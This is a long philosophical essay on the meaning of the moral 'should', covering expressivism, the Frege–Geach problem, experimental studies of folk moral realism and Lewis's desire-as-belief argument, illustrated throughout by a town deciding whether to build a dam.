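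Gibbard also explains how the moral "should" differs from other kinds. To think an act morally wrong, and not just silly, is roughly to think it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others. If you take a piece of cake I was hoping for, I may briefly resent you, then reflect that you had as much right to it as I did. I have in effect planned not to resent you, although I can't simply choose what to feel. So Gibbard can agree with the reader who said that the moral "should" is not the instrumental one, without adding moral facts to the world.

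This affects what Ben can learn from ideal-adviser theories. Suppose he finds out that a calm, fully informed version of himself would favour the dam. For Gibbard, that is a psychological finding and doesn't entail that the town should build it. But if Ben already plans to trust judgements he would make under those conditions, he can conclude that the town should build it. The evidence changes his view about what to do only because he also accepts a premise about which judgements to trust.

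Stephen Finlay, in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), argues instead that the moral "should" is a kind of instrumental "should". In his view, "should" always relates an action to some end. "We should build the dam" means roughly that, of the options available, building it is the most likely to achieve the end, which we leave unstated when we expect or want our listeners to share it. If Anna's end is preventing the flood and Ben's is saving the river, both are right. Unlike the commenter, Finlay doesn't take the claim to be about anyone's utility. Ben can agree that building the dam is what the town should do *in order to prevent the flood*, whatever he wants.

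Finlay explains the apparent disagreement by how people use such claims in conversation. By leaving out her end, Anna speaks as if everyone shared it, which puts pressure on Ben to act on it. Ben's "no" rejects that end, not her claim about how to achieve it. *The Frege-Geach Problem* (Woods, 2017) cites Finlay's book as a sophisticated development of the idea that conversation, rather than the meaning of the words, connects moral claims with attitudes. The difficulty is that Ben could say "What you said is false", and he wouldn't take it back on learning which end Anna had in mind. Finlay can reply that people are imprecise about what they are rejecting, and experiments on ordinary usage might show how often.

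Realists have the simplest explanation of the disagreement. They say Anna and Ben are making incompatible claims about a single fact that doesn't depend on either of them, so at least one of them is wrong. This counts in favour of realism as an account of what people mean, but it doesn't show that the fact exists, since an error theorist can give the same account. Naturalist realists also have to show that both speakers' words refer to the same property, which was the problem on Moral Twin Earth. Gibbard argues that anyone who explains plans in terms of beliefs about what we ought to do must also explain what "ought" means, and that it is easier to start from decisions, which we already understand.

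### The Frege–Geach problem

Expressivism handles disagreement well, but it has trouble with ordinary reasoning. Anna might argue:

1. We should protect the town.
2. If we should protect the town, we should build the dam.
3. So we should build the dam.

This argument is plainly valid. But the words "we should protect the town" express support for protecting the town only in line 1. Someone who doesn't care about the town can accept line 2. If the words get their meaning from the support they express, they seem to mean something different in the two lines. The argument would then fail for the same reason as this one: Barclays is a bank, banks are the edges of rivers, so Barclays is the edge of a river.

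Peter Geach raised the problem against Hare in 1960, using Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the force with which someone utters it. "The dam will hold" has the same content whether the engineers assert it, ask whether it is true or put it after "if". Expressivists explain moral sentences by their force, so they must also explain what those sentences mean when used without it. The utility analysis avoids this problem because "I will get utility from the dam" means the same after "if" as it does on its own. Finlay's analysis avoids it too, as long as the end stays the same throughout the argument.

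Hare pointed out that commands can appear in conditional sentences. "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one" makes sense, and it doesn't command anything unless there is beer. But as Woods notes, a command can't go in the if-clause. "If get me a beer, there's beer" is nonsense. A "we should" statement can go there, as in a sentence that begins "If we should protect the town".

Hare also suggested that understanding "if" is just knowing which inferences it allows. James Dreier replies with an invented word, "hiyo". Suppose we say "Bob is hiyo" only to greet Bob. We know how "if" works, but we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, then he's in Princeton" means. An expressivist has to show that moral sentences are better suited to conditionals than greetings are.

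Blackburn first proposed that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. On this view, Anna uses line 2 to disapprove of anyone who favours protecting the town without favouring the dam. If she then accepts line 1 and rejects line 3, she has a combination of attitudes she disapproves of. Mark van Roojen objected that this isn't the same as contradicting herself. Suppose a tyrant will shoot hostages unless everyone who favours protecting the town also favours the dam. It might then be wrong to favour one without the other, but it wouldn't follow that the town should build the dam.

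Blackburn later treated line 2 as expressing a commitment either to give up favouring the town's protection or to favour the dam. If Anna still accepts line 1, she can meet that commitment only by accepting line 3. This avoids van Roojen's objection, because line 2 no longer expresses disapproval of an attitude.

Gibbard's solution covers arguments that mix facts with plans. He represents a judgement by the combinations of facts and plans that it rules out. In a simple version for the dam, there are four:

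| | Plan to build | Plan to leave the river alone |
|---|---|---|
| The dam would hold | A | B |
| The dam would fail | C | D |

Anna accepts that if the dam would hold, the town should build it, which rules out B. The engineers' findings then rule out C and D. Only A is left, so she concludes that the town should build the dam. Ben thinks the town should leave the river alone in either case, which rules out A and C. The same findings leave him with B. Evidence about the dam can eliminate a row of the table, but it can't eliminate a column unless the person already accepts a judgement that connects whether the dam would hold with whether the town should build it.

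Gibbard still has to explain the word "not". Consider three people:

- Fay doesn't think that the town should build the dam, because she hasn't made up her mind.
- George thinks it isn't true that the town should build the dam, because either choice would be fine.
- Hanna thinks the town should not build the dam.

Fay has no plan to build, and Hanna has a plan not to build. The "not" can go only in these two places, so George's view seems to be missing. Gibbard answers that judgements of this kind can also be restrictions on preferences. To think an option okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. George thinks both the dam and the river are okay, so he rules out preferring either to the other, while Fay hasn't ruled out either preference.

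The philosopher Mark Schroeder objects that Blackburn and Gibbard assume what they need to explain. Believing that the dam will hold conflicts with believing that it won't because the two beliefs can't both be true. It is less clear why tolerating something should conflict with disapproving of it, when both attitudes have the same object. Schroeder instead builds moral judgements out of a single attitude, which he calls "being for". Thinking that murder is wrong is being for blaming people for murder, and thinking that it isn't wrong is being for not blaming them. This supplies the missing place for "not", and the two judgements conflict because blaming people for murder is incompatible with not blaming them.

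Schroeder's approach has serious drawbacks. To handle a sentence like "Murder is wrong or the dam will hold", he has to explain ordinary beliefs in the same way, so that believing that grass is green becomes being for proceeding as if grass is green. He acknowledges that the resulting theory has trouble with other parts of language, such as words for possibility. Woods doesn't think his objection to the other expressivists is conclusive, since conflicting attitudes like approval and disapproval are familiar even if nobody has fully explained them. He thinks expressivist theories of meaning are too undeveloped for us to conclude that they can't solve the problem.

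Hybrid theories avoid the problem by saying that a moral claim expresses a belief as well as an attitude. "We should build the dam" might express the belief that building it has some property G, together with approval of whatever has G. The belief's content stays the same after "if", so it can explain why moral arguments are valid. But different people may approve of different properties. If Anna believes that the dam would protect people and Ben believes that it would destroy a river, their beliefs don't contradict each other, and the hybrid theorist has to appeal to Anna's and Ben's attitudes to explain why they disagree.

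## How people use and follow the moral "should"

Several theories of "we should" rely on claims about ordinary speakers. Mackie thought people mean to state an objective truth when they call something wrong. The 2008 commenter thought people mostly say "we should" when they would get utility from helping others. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments relevant to both claims.

### Facts, opinions and mistakes

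Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions or taste. One factual statement was that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, and one moral statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The conventions included not wearing pyjamas to a seminar, and the matters of taste included whether Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion.

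The experimenters then picked five statements that each student felt strongly about, and told the student that someone else disagreed. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that possibly neither of them was. A statement scored 3 if the student had called it true or false and thought someone must be mistaken. It scored 1 if the student had called it an opinion and thought possibly nobody was mistaken, and 2 if the student gave one answer of each kind. A second experiment, with 76 participants, replaced the first question with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?"

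| Kind of statement | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Morality | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

On average, the students treated moral claims almost like factual ones, but their answers depended heavily on the topic. In the first experiment, 68 per cent called it true that opening fire on a crowd is wrong. Only 8 per cent called it true that assisted death is permissible, and 2 per cent said the same of a statement about abortion. This is partly because the students agreed less about abortion. Disagreement can't be the whole reason, because nearly all of them thought anonymous donations to charity were good, yet only 36 per cent called this true. The table probably exaggerates how objective the students found morality in general, because it covers only statements they felt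 strongly about, and they tended to be more objectivist about such moral claims.

According to the philosopher James Beebe, Goodwin and Darley later found that people treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good deeds. They also found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think most people accept it.

Calling a claim true doesn't make someone a realist. In the first experiment, 80 per cent of the students called a statement about red lights true, although people invented the rules about red lights. A subjectivist can call moral claims true in the same way.

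### Separating realists from relativists

The question about mistakes has a similar flaw. Suppose Anna thinks that the majority in each culture determines what is right there. If two people from her town disagree about the dam, she will say that one of them is mistaken, and she will look like a realist. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) lists this among ten problems with earlier studies. Another is that participants may answer a question the researchers didn't intend, such as whether an act is wrong or whether anyone can know that it is. *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (Pölzler, 2016) reexamined four early studies, including Goodwin and Darley's, and concluded that most people seem to be realists about some moral issues and anti-realists about others.

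For their own study, Pölzler and Wright first taught participants the difference between a moral judgement and a claim about what morality is, and tested whether they had understood it. Participants then read about two people from the same culture who disagreed about a moral issue. They could say that one person was right and the other wrong, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that neither was right or wrong. Anyone who chose the first answer then read about the same dispute between people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with the majority in their own culture. The researchers classified participants as realists if they still said that one person was right and the other wrong. A third scenario identified participants who thought that God's commands determine what is right, and the researchers classified them as realists too.

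Pölzler and Wright recruited 172 Americans, some of them students and the rest paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 55 who failed attention checks, rushed or gave poor explanations. The other 117 gave anti-realist answers 77 per cent of the time to questions about morality in general and 89 per cent to questions about specific issues. Half of them gave consistently anti-realist answers, and nobody gave consistently realist ones.

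Much of the difference from earlier studies comes from the scoring. When Pölzler and Wright rescored their data, counting as realists everyone who thought someone was mistaken in the dispute within one culture, the share of realist answers about specific issues rose from 11 to 40 per cent.

Pölzler and Wright's method may instead undercount realists. To count as a realist, a participant had to choose "one is right and the other is wrong" from four answers twice, which someone answering at random would do at most one time in sixteen. Confused participants would therefore look like anti-realists. Pölzler and Wright report that the same task made people look realist about science, so confusion can't fully explain the anti-realist answers about morality. But their ten moral statements covered topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and none covered murder or rape. Only 2 per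 cent of answers about racial discrimination in hiring were realist, whereas 79 per cent of the participants in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment thought there could be a correct answer about discrimination. The questions differed, and Pölzler and Wright's statement said that discrimination is *not* wrong, which may have confused some people.

The answers also changed with the wording. When asked about morality in general, 47 per cent said that both people in a dispute were right, which the researchers took to mean that each individual determines what is right. But only 7 per cent chose this view when the researchers stated it directly, as the claim that an action is wrong only if you believe it is. Similarly, 30 per cent chose the theory that moral claims only express feelings, but only 3 per cent thought morality was like exclaiming "Yeah!" or "That sucks!" Pölzler and Wright conclude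 that many people think moral truth depends partly on the individual and partly on the culture. The participants may instead have been fairly sure that morality isn't objective without having a settled view about what it is.

When asked directly about moral sentences in general, 73 per cent of participants said that such sentences are true or false. This bears on expressivism, and Pölzler and Wright have elsewhere used similar answers as evidence on whether moral sentences state facts. An expressivist can reply that people often use language well without being able to explain how it works, and quasi-realists expect people to call moral claims true anyway.

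Most of this research used American participants, but Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues, in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, found that Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants attributed objectivity to moral statements in very similar patterns. The variation between issues is probably not peculiar to American students, though a flaw in the questions could produce the same pattern everywhere. Training in philosophy may not make much difference either. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* reports that people attribute less objectivity to moral progress and moral knowledge than to scientific progress and scientific knowledge, and that a sample of philosophers and philosophy students did the same.

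These studies are harder to compare than they should be because, as Moss et al. (2025) point out, researchers have used different names for the same position and the same name for different positions.

### Disagreeing when neither need be wrong

Horgan and Timmons assumed that if we and the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth disagree about what is right, our claims can't both be true. Many philosophers make the same inference about moral disagreements in general. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary speakers make it too.

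Their participants read about Dylan, who tries out an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. One speaker says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and another, Jim, says that he did. The first speaker is from Jim's own culture, from a tribe in the Amazon, or from another planet. In the second experiment, 521 people each saw one version and rated one statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). These were the average ratings:

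| Who defends Dylan | "Jim and the other speaker disagree" | "At least one of them must be incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's culture | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Someone from an Amazonian tribe | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| An extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |

Participants thought the speakers disagreed in every version, but they were less sure that anyone had to be incorrect when the speakers were less alike. In a third experiment, with 299 people, the rating for "at least one must be incorrect" averaged 5.2 when an extraterrestrial said that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter, and 3.7 when an extraterrestrial made a claim about the stabbing. This suggests that participants weren't simply being lenient towards extraterrestrials.

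The results don't show that participants thought both speakers were right. The average rating of 4.2 is close to the midpoint of the scale, and individual ratings varied widely. Each person also answered only one of the two questions, so we don't know how many would say both that the speakers disagree and that neither need be incorrect. Still, if everyone made the inference that Horgan and Timmons relied on, the ratings in the two columns should have fallen together.

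Khoo and Knobe explain the results by what speakers propose. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, although neither has said anything true or false. In their view, people who make opposing moral claims can likewise be making incompatible proposals, even if both claims are true. This is close to Stevenson's disagreement in attitude, and it would help a naturalist who thinks "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. According to Finlay (2017), relativists used to have to explain why people with compatible claims seem to disagree, but evidence of this kind now seems to leave their opponents with something to explain.

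Anna and Ben, however, live in the same town. When both speakers came from the same culture, participants mostly agreed that at least one must be incorrect. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo (2014), in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, also conclude that people's answers depend on the moral claim and on how similar the people who disagree are. Relativism that ties moral truth to a culture predicts this pattern. The commenter's proposal doesn't predict it so easily, because two people from the same culture can get utility from quite different things.

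### Evidence about meaning and evidence about morality

Khoo and Knobe use the word "here" to explain what such experiments can show. Suppose one person says that the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second, and someone elsewhere says that here it isn't. Asking English speakers whether at least one of the two must be wrong would help us work out what "here" means, even if those speakers had false beliefs about physics. But we would not use their answers to find out whether light travels at the same speed everywhere.

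Some realists argue that morality seems objective to ordinary people, which gives us some reason to believe it is objective until someone shows otherwise. If Pölzler and Wright are right, that first claim is false, at least for Americans who have thought about the question for a while. Brink had said that his version of the argument concerned what moral thought and practice presuppose, so it didn't predict the results of a "Gallup poll". For instance, someone might tick "both people are right" in a survey but still argue that opponents of abortion are mistaken. Pölzler and Wright answer that realists have offered little evidence that people's unreflective thinking is realist, and that early attempts to measure it suggest it isn't.

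The survey answers are weak evidence for or against moral facts, for the same reason Harman gave about moral observations. Goodwin and Darley found that students who based their ethics on a divine being were more likely to treat moral claims as objective, and a religious upbringing could have this effect whether or not moral facts exist.

Anti-realist answers are also a problem for Mackie's error theory. If Anna means only that her culture's standards forbid letting the town flood, and they do, then what she says is true even if there is no Book of Morality.

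### Choosing the "nice" option

The commenter's second claim, that moral talk is mostly about altruism, is easier to test by watching what people do. Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, asked people recruited on Mechanical Turk to choose how much money they and two strangers would receive:

| Option | Chooser | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13 cents | 13 cents | 13 cents |
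| Efficient | 15 cents | 23 cents | 13 cents |

The strangers made no decisions. Half the participants read that choosing the equal option was "to be nice" and choosing the efficient one was "not to be nice", and the other half read the reverse. In the first study, which had 498 participants, 47.2 per cent chose the equal option when it was labelled "nice", and 5.6 per cent chose it when it was labelled "not nice".

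Altruism can't easily explain this. The equal option takes ten cents from the second person and two from the chooser, and the third person gains nothing. Someone who only wanted everyone to have more money would never choose it, but nearly half the participants chose it when it was the "nice" one.

People who chose the "nice" option also tended to be more generous in another game, so they weren't unusually indifferent to other people. Everyone played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could keep ten cents or give the other player twenty. When equality was "nice", 49.1 per cent of the people who chose it cooperated, compared with 22.7 per cent of those who chose efficiency. When efficiency was "nice", 36.3 per cent of the people who chose it cooperated, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who chose equality, though so few people chose equality that this difference could be due to chance.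 The pattern was clearer in a second study, in which 379 people decided how much of ten cents to give to a stranger. In each version, people who chose the "nice" option gave away more.

Economists often explain generosity by assuming that people care about other people's payoffs or about inequality. We can write a simple utility function of this kind, in which *a* is the weight someone gives to the others' total and *b* is how much they dislike the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs:

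U = own payoff + *a* × others' total − *b* × gap

The equal option is worth 13 + 26*a* and the efficient one 15 + 36*a* − 10*b*, so this person chooses equality if *b* is greater than *a* + 0.2. The label "nice" does not affect either value. Capraro and Rand assigned the labels at random, so both groups should have contained about the same mix of people and chosen equality at about the same rate.

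Suppose we add a bonus, *m*, for doing whatever seems right. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the equal option is worth 15.6 and the efficient one 17.6. A bonus of 3 for the "nice" option is enough to make this person choose equality under one label and efficiency under the other. People with a large *m* would also tend to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, since most people think cooperating is right. Capraro and Rand argue that people have this kind of preference for doing what they think is morally right.

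The participants who made these choices never saw the words "morally right". In another study, 369 people read the rules and said which option was morally right. When equality was called "nice", 76.8 per cent picked equality, and when efficiency was called "nice", 86.4 per cent picked efficiency. A further study told participants what five earlier players had chosen. When four of the five had chosen efficiency, 53.6 per cent of participants still chose equality if it was called "nice". So people weren't just copying what they thought others would do.

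The stakes were tiny, and people might ignore a label if thousands of pounds depended on their choice. The labels also made it fairly plain what the experimenters considered appropriate, though Capraro and Rand did this deliberately to study how people respond to such cues. The efficient option also paid the chooser more, and the "nice" option always meant acting rather than leaving the payoffs alone. Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, redesigned the experiment to remove these problems and registered their plan in advance. With 801 participants, they again found that a preference for doing the right thing explained giving to a stranger. The wish to do good was about as strong as the wish to avoid doing bad. An account of the work in Science Trends adds that people may still care about outcomes, and that the results don't show whether they choose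 the right action to feel good or to look good.

The axioms of utility theory still let a decision theorist represent these choices by treating "I did the nice thing" as part of the outcome. In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger develop a way to tell from people's choices whether they care about a decision itself as well as its consequences. But adding "I did the nice thing" to the outcome makes the commenter's analysis circular. If "we should do X" means that we would get utility from X, and part of that utility comes from doing what we should, we need to know what "should" means before we can work out the utility.

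### Loyalty, authority and purity

*When Morality Opposes Justice* (2007), which the 2008 comment itself cited, makes altruism look too narrow. In it, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham argued that political liberals base their moral views mainly on preventing harm and being fair, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. The paper draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures build their moral codes on these five concerns. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, the theory's supporters call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding".

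Suppose a third resident opposes the dam because it would flood the town's old cemetery. She says "We shouldn't disturb the dead", and she would say it even if no living person minded, so she isn't reporting that she would enjoy helping anyone. A defender of the commenter could say that she is really protecting the families' feelings, and for many people that may be true. Loyalty and obedience are easier to explain this way, because a group whose members are loyal often looks after them. Purity is the hardest to explain, since people condemn some acts as degrading even when they can't name anyone who is worse off.

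The theory has changed since 2007. PsyPost reports that critics asked for a clearer theory and a better questionnaire, and that Mohammad Atari and colleagues responded with a questionnaire they developed using people from many cultures, not mostly Western ones. They split fairness into equality, which means treating people or sharing things equally, and proportionality, which means rewarding people according to what they contribute. The union in Stevenson's example could appeal to equality by saying that the workers should earn as much as everyone else, or to proportionality by saying that they should earn more because they work harder.

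These questionnaires record what people say matters when they decide whether something is wrong. Someone could score highly on purity and still think the cemetery question is a matter of fact, custom or feeling. So the finding that moral concerns extend beyond altruism conflicts only with theories that make altruism part of what "should" means.

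## Can a belief about value do the work of a desire?

If Ben came to believe that no river is worth a flood, he would change his vote only if the belief affected what he wanted. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists think moral judgements usually motivate people, but only because most people also want to do what is right.

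Michael Smith wanted to explain how moral judgements could be beliefs and still motivate people if, as Humeans hold, beliefs never motivate anyone without a separate desire. Expressivists avoid the puzzle by denying that moral judgements are beliefs, externalists such as Brink and Railton by denying that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and anti-Humeans by denying that beliefs need a separate desire to motivate. Smith kept a weaker form of internalism, on which moral judgements motivate anyone who is practically rational.

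Smith argued that when someone persuades a good person to vote differently, her motivation reliably changes along with her judgement. An externalist has to say that she wanted all along to do whatever was right, and has now learned what that is. Smith thought this made good people sound like fetishists about rightness, when in fact good people also care directly about their neighbours. But a person can care about both, and someone who doesn't yet know which option is right may have little to guide her except the desire to do what is right.

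Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief* (first published in 1988), takes the Humean side. He imagines a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy, so you reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good if Meane got the job. An anti-Humean will say that this belief moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which gave you no pleasure but still moved you.

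Examples like this can't settle the dispute, because a Humean can always say that the person also has a cold desire. Lewis therefore looked for a difference in how beliefs and desires respond to evidence.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis (1999) gives the simplest version of this question in *Desire as belief II*, a sequel first published in 1996. He restates Hume in the language of decision theory, saying that our actions serve our values according to our credences, and then asks whether a credence could also be a value.

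Let A be the proposition that the river survives, and G the proposition that its survival is good. P is Ben's credence, and D is how strongly he desires something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's argument makes two assumptions about every rational state of mind:

- Desire-as-belief: Ben's desire for A is exactly as strong as his credence in G, so D(A) = P(G).
- Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how strongly Ben desires A.

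The contradiction takes five steps:

1. Suppose Ben learns A and conditionalizes. His new credence in G is P(G | A).
2. By desire-as-belief, his new desire for A is also P(G | A).
3. By invariance, his desire for A hasn't changed, so it is still P(G).
4. So P(G | A) = P(G). In other words, A and G are independent.
5. This must hold in every rational state, including the ones Ben reaches by learning other things. But conditionalization can make independent propositions dependent.

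To see how, suppose A and G start out independent, and Ben has a credence of 0.5 in each. He asks an adviser who knows both answers whether A and G are both false, and she tells him they aren't, so he learns only "A or G".

| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| The river survives, and its survival is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The river survives, and its survival isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
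| The river is lost, but its survival would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The river is lost, and its survival wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Ben's credence in G rises from 1/2 to 2/3. His credence in G given A stays at 1/2, because the two cases in which the river survives are still equally probable. According to desire-as-belief, he should now desire the river's survival to degree 2/3. If he then learns that it survives, he should desire this only to degree 1/2, which violates invariance.

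Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring only a rough match between desire and credence doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If Ben's credences in A and G both start at 0.01, the adviser's answer raises his credence in G to about 0.50 and leaves his credence in G given A at 0.01. The argument fails if Ben is already certain about A or about G. But if rational people had to be certain from the start about what is good, no evidence could change their minds.

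Invariance follows from the decision theory Lewis used, which Richard Jeffrey developed, if Ben's desires for completely specific possibilities stay fixed. In this theory, Ben's desire for A is an average of how much he desires each way A could come true, weighted by how probable that way is given A. These weights already assume A, so learning A doesn't change them. Williams (2010) gives the short derivation in *Counterfactual desire as belief*.

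*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) offers anti-Humeans one escape, which is to switch to causal decision theory. This theory weights outcomes by how probable they would be if the agent acted in a certain way, so invariance no longer follows. But Williams shows that on the usual formulations a similar contradiction returns for agents who know the objective chances. He prefers to question step 5, because it isn't obvious that anyone could learn only "A or G". That reply needs an account of which things a person can learn without learning anything else, and the adviser seems to have told Ben only "A or G".

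### Letting "good" depend on the speaker

Lewis assumed that G is the same proposition throughout the argument. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. Suppose that when Ben says the river's survival is good, he means that he approves of it. The adviser's answer changes his state of mind, so it may also change which proposition his sentence expresses. His credence in the proposition it used to express is now 2/3, but his credence in the one it expresses now might be 1/2, which could match his desire.

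Lewis thought this was "too easy". However strong Ben's desire is, his credence in some proposition probably matches it exactly. That proposition might be about a roulette wheel, and nothing makes it mean that the river's survival is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that philosophers already defend theories on which goodness depends on the speaker's attitudes, so nobody has to invent one for the purpose.

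A familiar problem for those theories is that Anna and Ben don't contradict each other if each is reporting their own approval. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has missed something or reacted badly. This gives Anna and Ben a reason to keep talking, but only while the assumption is plausible. If Ben simply loves rivers more, neither has missed anything.

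Another of their proposals keeps goodness fixed and lets only rightness vary. The right act for Ben is the one that produces the most good by his own credences. This suits a realist better, because Anna and Ben can share a standard of goodness and pool their evidence about how to meet it. But Ben's belief that an act is right becomes partly a belief about his own credences, so desire is no longer linked to the fixed standard of goodness alone.

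### Separating facts from values

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) keep G fixed and restrict what Ben can learn. They divide every possibility into a factual part, such as whether the river survives, and an evaluative part, such as whether its survival is good. An agent's credence in any combination is her credence in the factual part multiplied by her credence in the evaluative part. As long as Ben learns only facts, A and G remain independent, so he can satisfy both of Lewis's assumptions. "A or G" mixes fact and value, so their model excludes it.

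This proves that the two assumptions are compatible, but in this model evidence cannot settle terminal values, because no fact can ever change Ben's credence in G. Railton treats social unrest as a sign of injustice, but learning of it would not change Ben's beliefs about what is good. Neither would learning about moral intuitions, since it is a psychological fact that poisoning a valley seems wrong to Anna.

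Bradley and List don't claim that people can always separate facts from values in this way. They agree with Lewis that three claims can't all be true: desire always matches belief about goodness, learning that something is true never changes how much a person desires it, and facts sometimes correlate with values. A Humean gives up the first. Anyone who thinks we can discover moral truths from facts needs the third, so they can keep the first only by giving up the second, invariance.

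They also argue that invariance loses its appeal once facts and values correlate. Suppose you are a poor sprinter and a good high-jumper, and you don't know how much each event counts towards being a good athlete. You will hope that jumping counts for more. If you then learn that you are going to run an excellent 100 metres, you may start to hope that sprinting counts for more instead.

### Whether getting something changes the desire for it

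In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates claims that people desire only what they don't yet have. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016) that Jeffrey's decision theory implies much the same thing, so Lewis's second assumption conflicts with the theory he was using. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) had already argued that invariance fails on the most common interpretations of desirability.

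Decision theorists often interpret Jeffrey's measure as news value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that something is true. Jeffrey gave a value of 0 to statements that couldn't be false, such as "the river will survive or it won't", because they are never news. The good news and the bad news, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average 0. Suppose Ben always thinks that keeping the river is 10 units better than losing it:

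| Ben's credence that the river will survive | Value of the news that it survives | Value of the news that it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +5 | −5 |
| 0.90 | +1 | −9 |
| 0.99 | +0.1 | −9.9 |

As Ben becomes more certain that the river will survive, hearing that it has survived is worth less to him, and once he is certain, the news is worth nothing. Invariance is therefore false for news value, and step 3 of Lewis's argument fails.

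Desire-as-belief then implies, strangely, that Ben must become less confident that the river's survival is good when he learns that the river is safe, because it requires his credence in G to match the news value of A. Bradley and Stefánsson reply in an earlier draft, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), that only the numbers change, because Ben still ranks the same outcomes in the same order. That is a good reply about desire, where the choice of zero is arbitrary, but it is harder to accept for a credence. If G is about objective goodness, the council's decision to drop the dam shouldn't be evidence against it.

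They reject the simple form of desire-as-belief anyway, because of a different example in which two of your friends fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save either one, so the thesis implies that you desire each rescue to a degree close to 1. You also desire saving both about twice as much as saving one, so you would need a credence close to 2 that saving both would be good, but no credence can exceed 1. By the same reasoning, with six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be at most 1/6.

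The simple thesis uses a single number for both how confident you are that something is good and how good you think it is. Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, illustrates the difference with his phone. Being sure that it works only half the time differs from thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly.

### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had proposed a thesis that keeps these two things apart. A rational person, he thinks, desires something to the degree that she expects goodness from it:

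D(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

Suppose Ben thinks that if the river survives, there is a 0.3 chance that the world will be good to degree 10 and a 0.7 chance that it will be good to degree 2. He should then desire the river's survival to degree 4.4. If moral evidence raised the first probability to 0.8, he should desire it to degree 8.4. So evidence about value, if there were any, could change what a rational person wants.

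The adviser's answer isn't a problem for Broome's formula, because the formula uses credences conditional on A. In the earlier example, Ben's credence in G given A was 1/2 both before and after the answer. Huw Price had pointed out in 1989 that Lewis's argument doesn't work against a thesis that matches desire with P(G | A) instead of P(G).

Broome thinks Humeans can accept his formula. They will say that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, which anti-Humeans will deny. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula follows from Jeffrey's theory once we sort possible worlds by how good they are, but they judge this by how desirable the agent finds each world, and sort the worlds again whenever the agent's desires change. Every coherent agent then satisfies the formula, including Gibbard's Caligula. The formula restricts what Ben may want only if something other than his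 own desires determines how good each world is.

Lewis discussed a thesis of that stronger kind, which he called Desire by Necessity. It sets D(A) equal to P(G | A), where G now stands for something objectively good happening and is the same for every rational agent. If Anna and Ben were both rational and shared all their credences, they could not then want different things. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, notes that Lewis did not try to refute this thesis, and suggests that he was too committed a Humean to think it had a real chance of being true. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, has since proved that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. To keep the thesis, a defender would now have to reject one of those conditions, as Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance.

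Campbell defends the thesis Lewis attacked. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. A rational agent is certain that H would be good, so desire-as-belief implies that she desires H to degree 1 and its negation to degree 0. Campbell uses Jeffrey's averaging rule to show that P(G) must therefore equal P(H | A). Her credence in G is already conditional on A, so learning A can't change it. Campbell thinks Lewis's mistake was to treat G as a separate fact that might or might not accompany A, as the table of four possibilities does.

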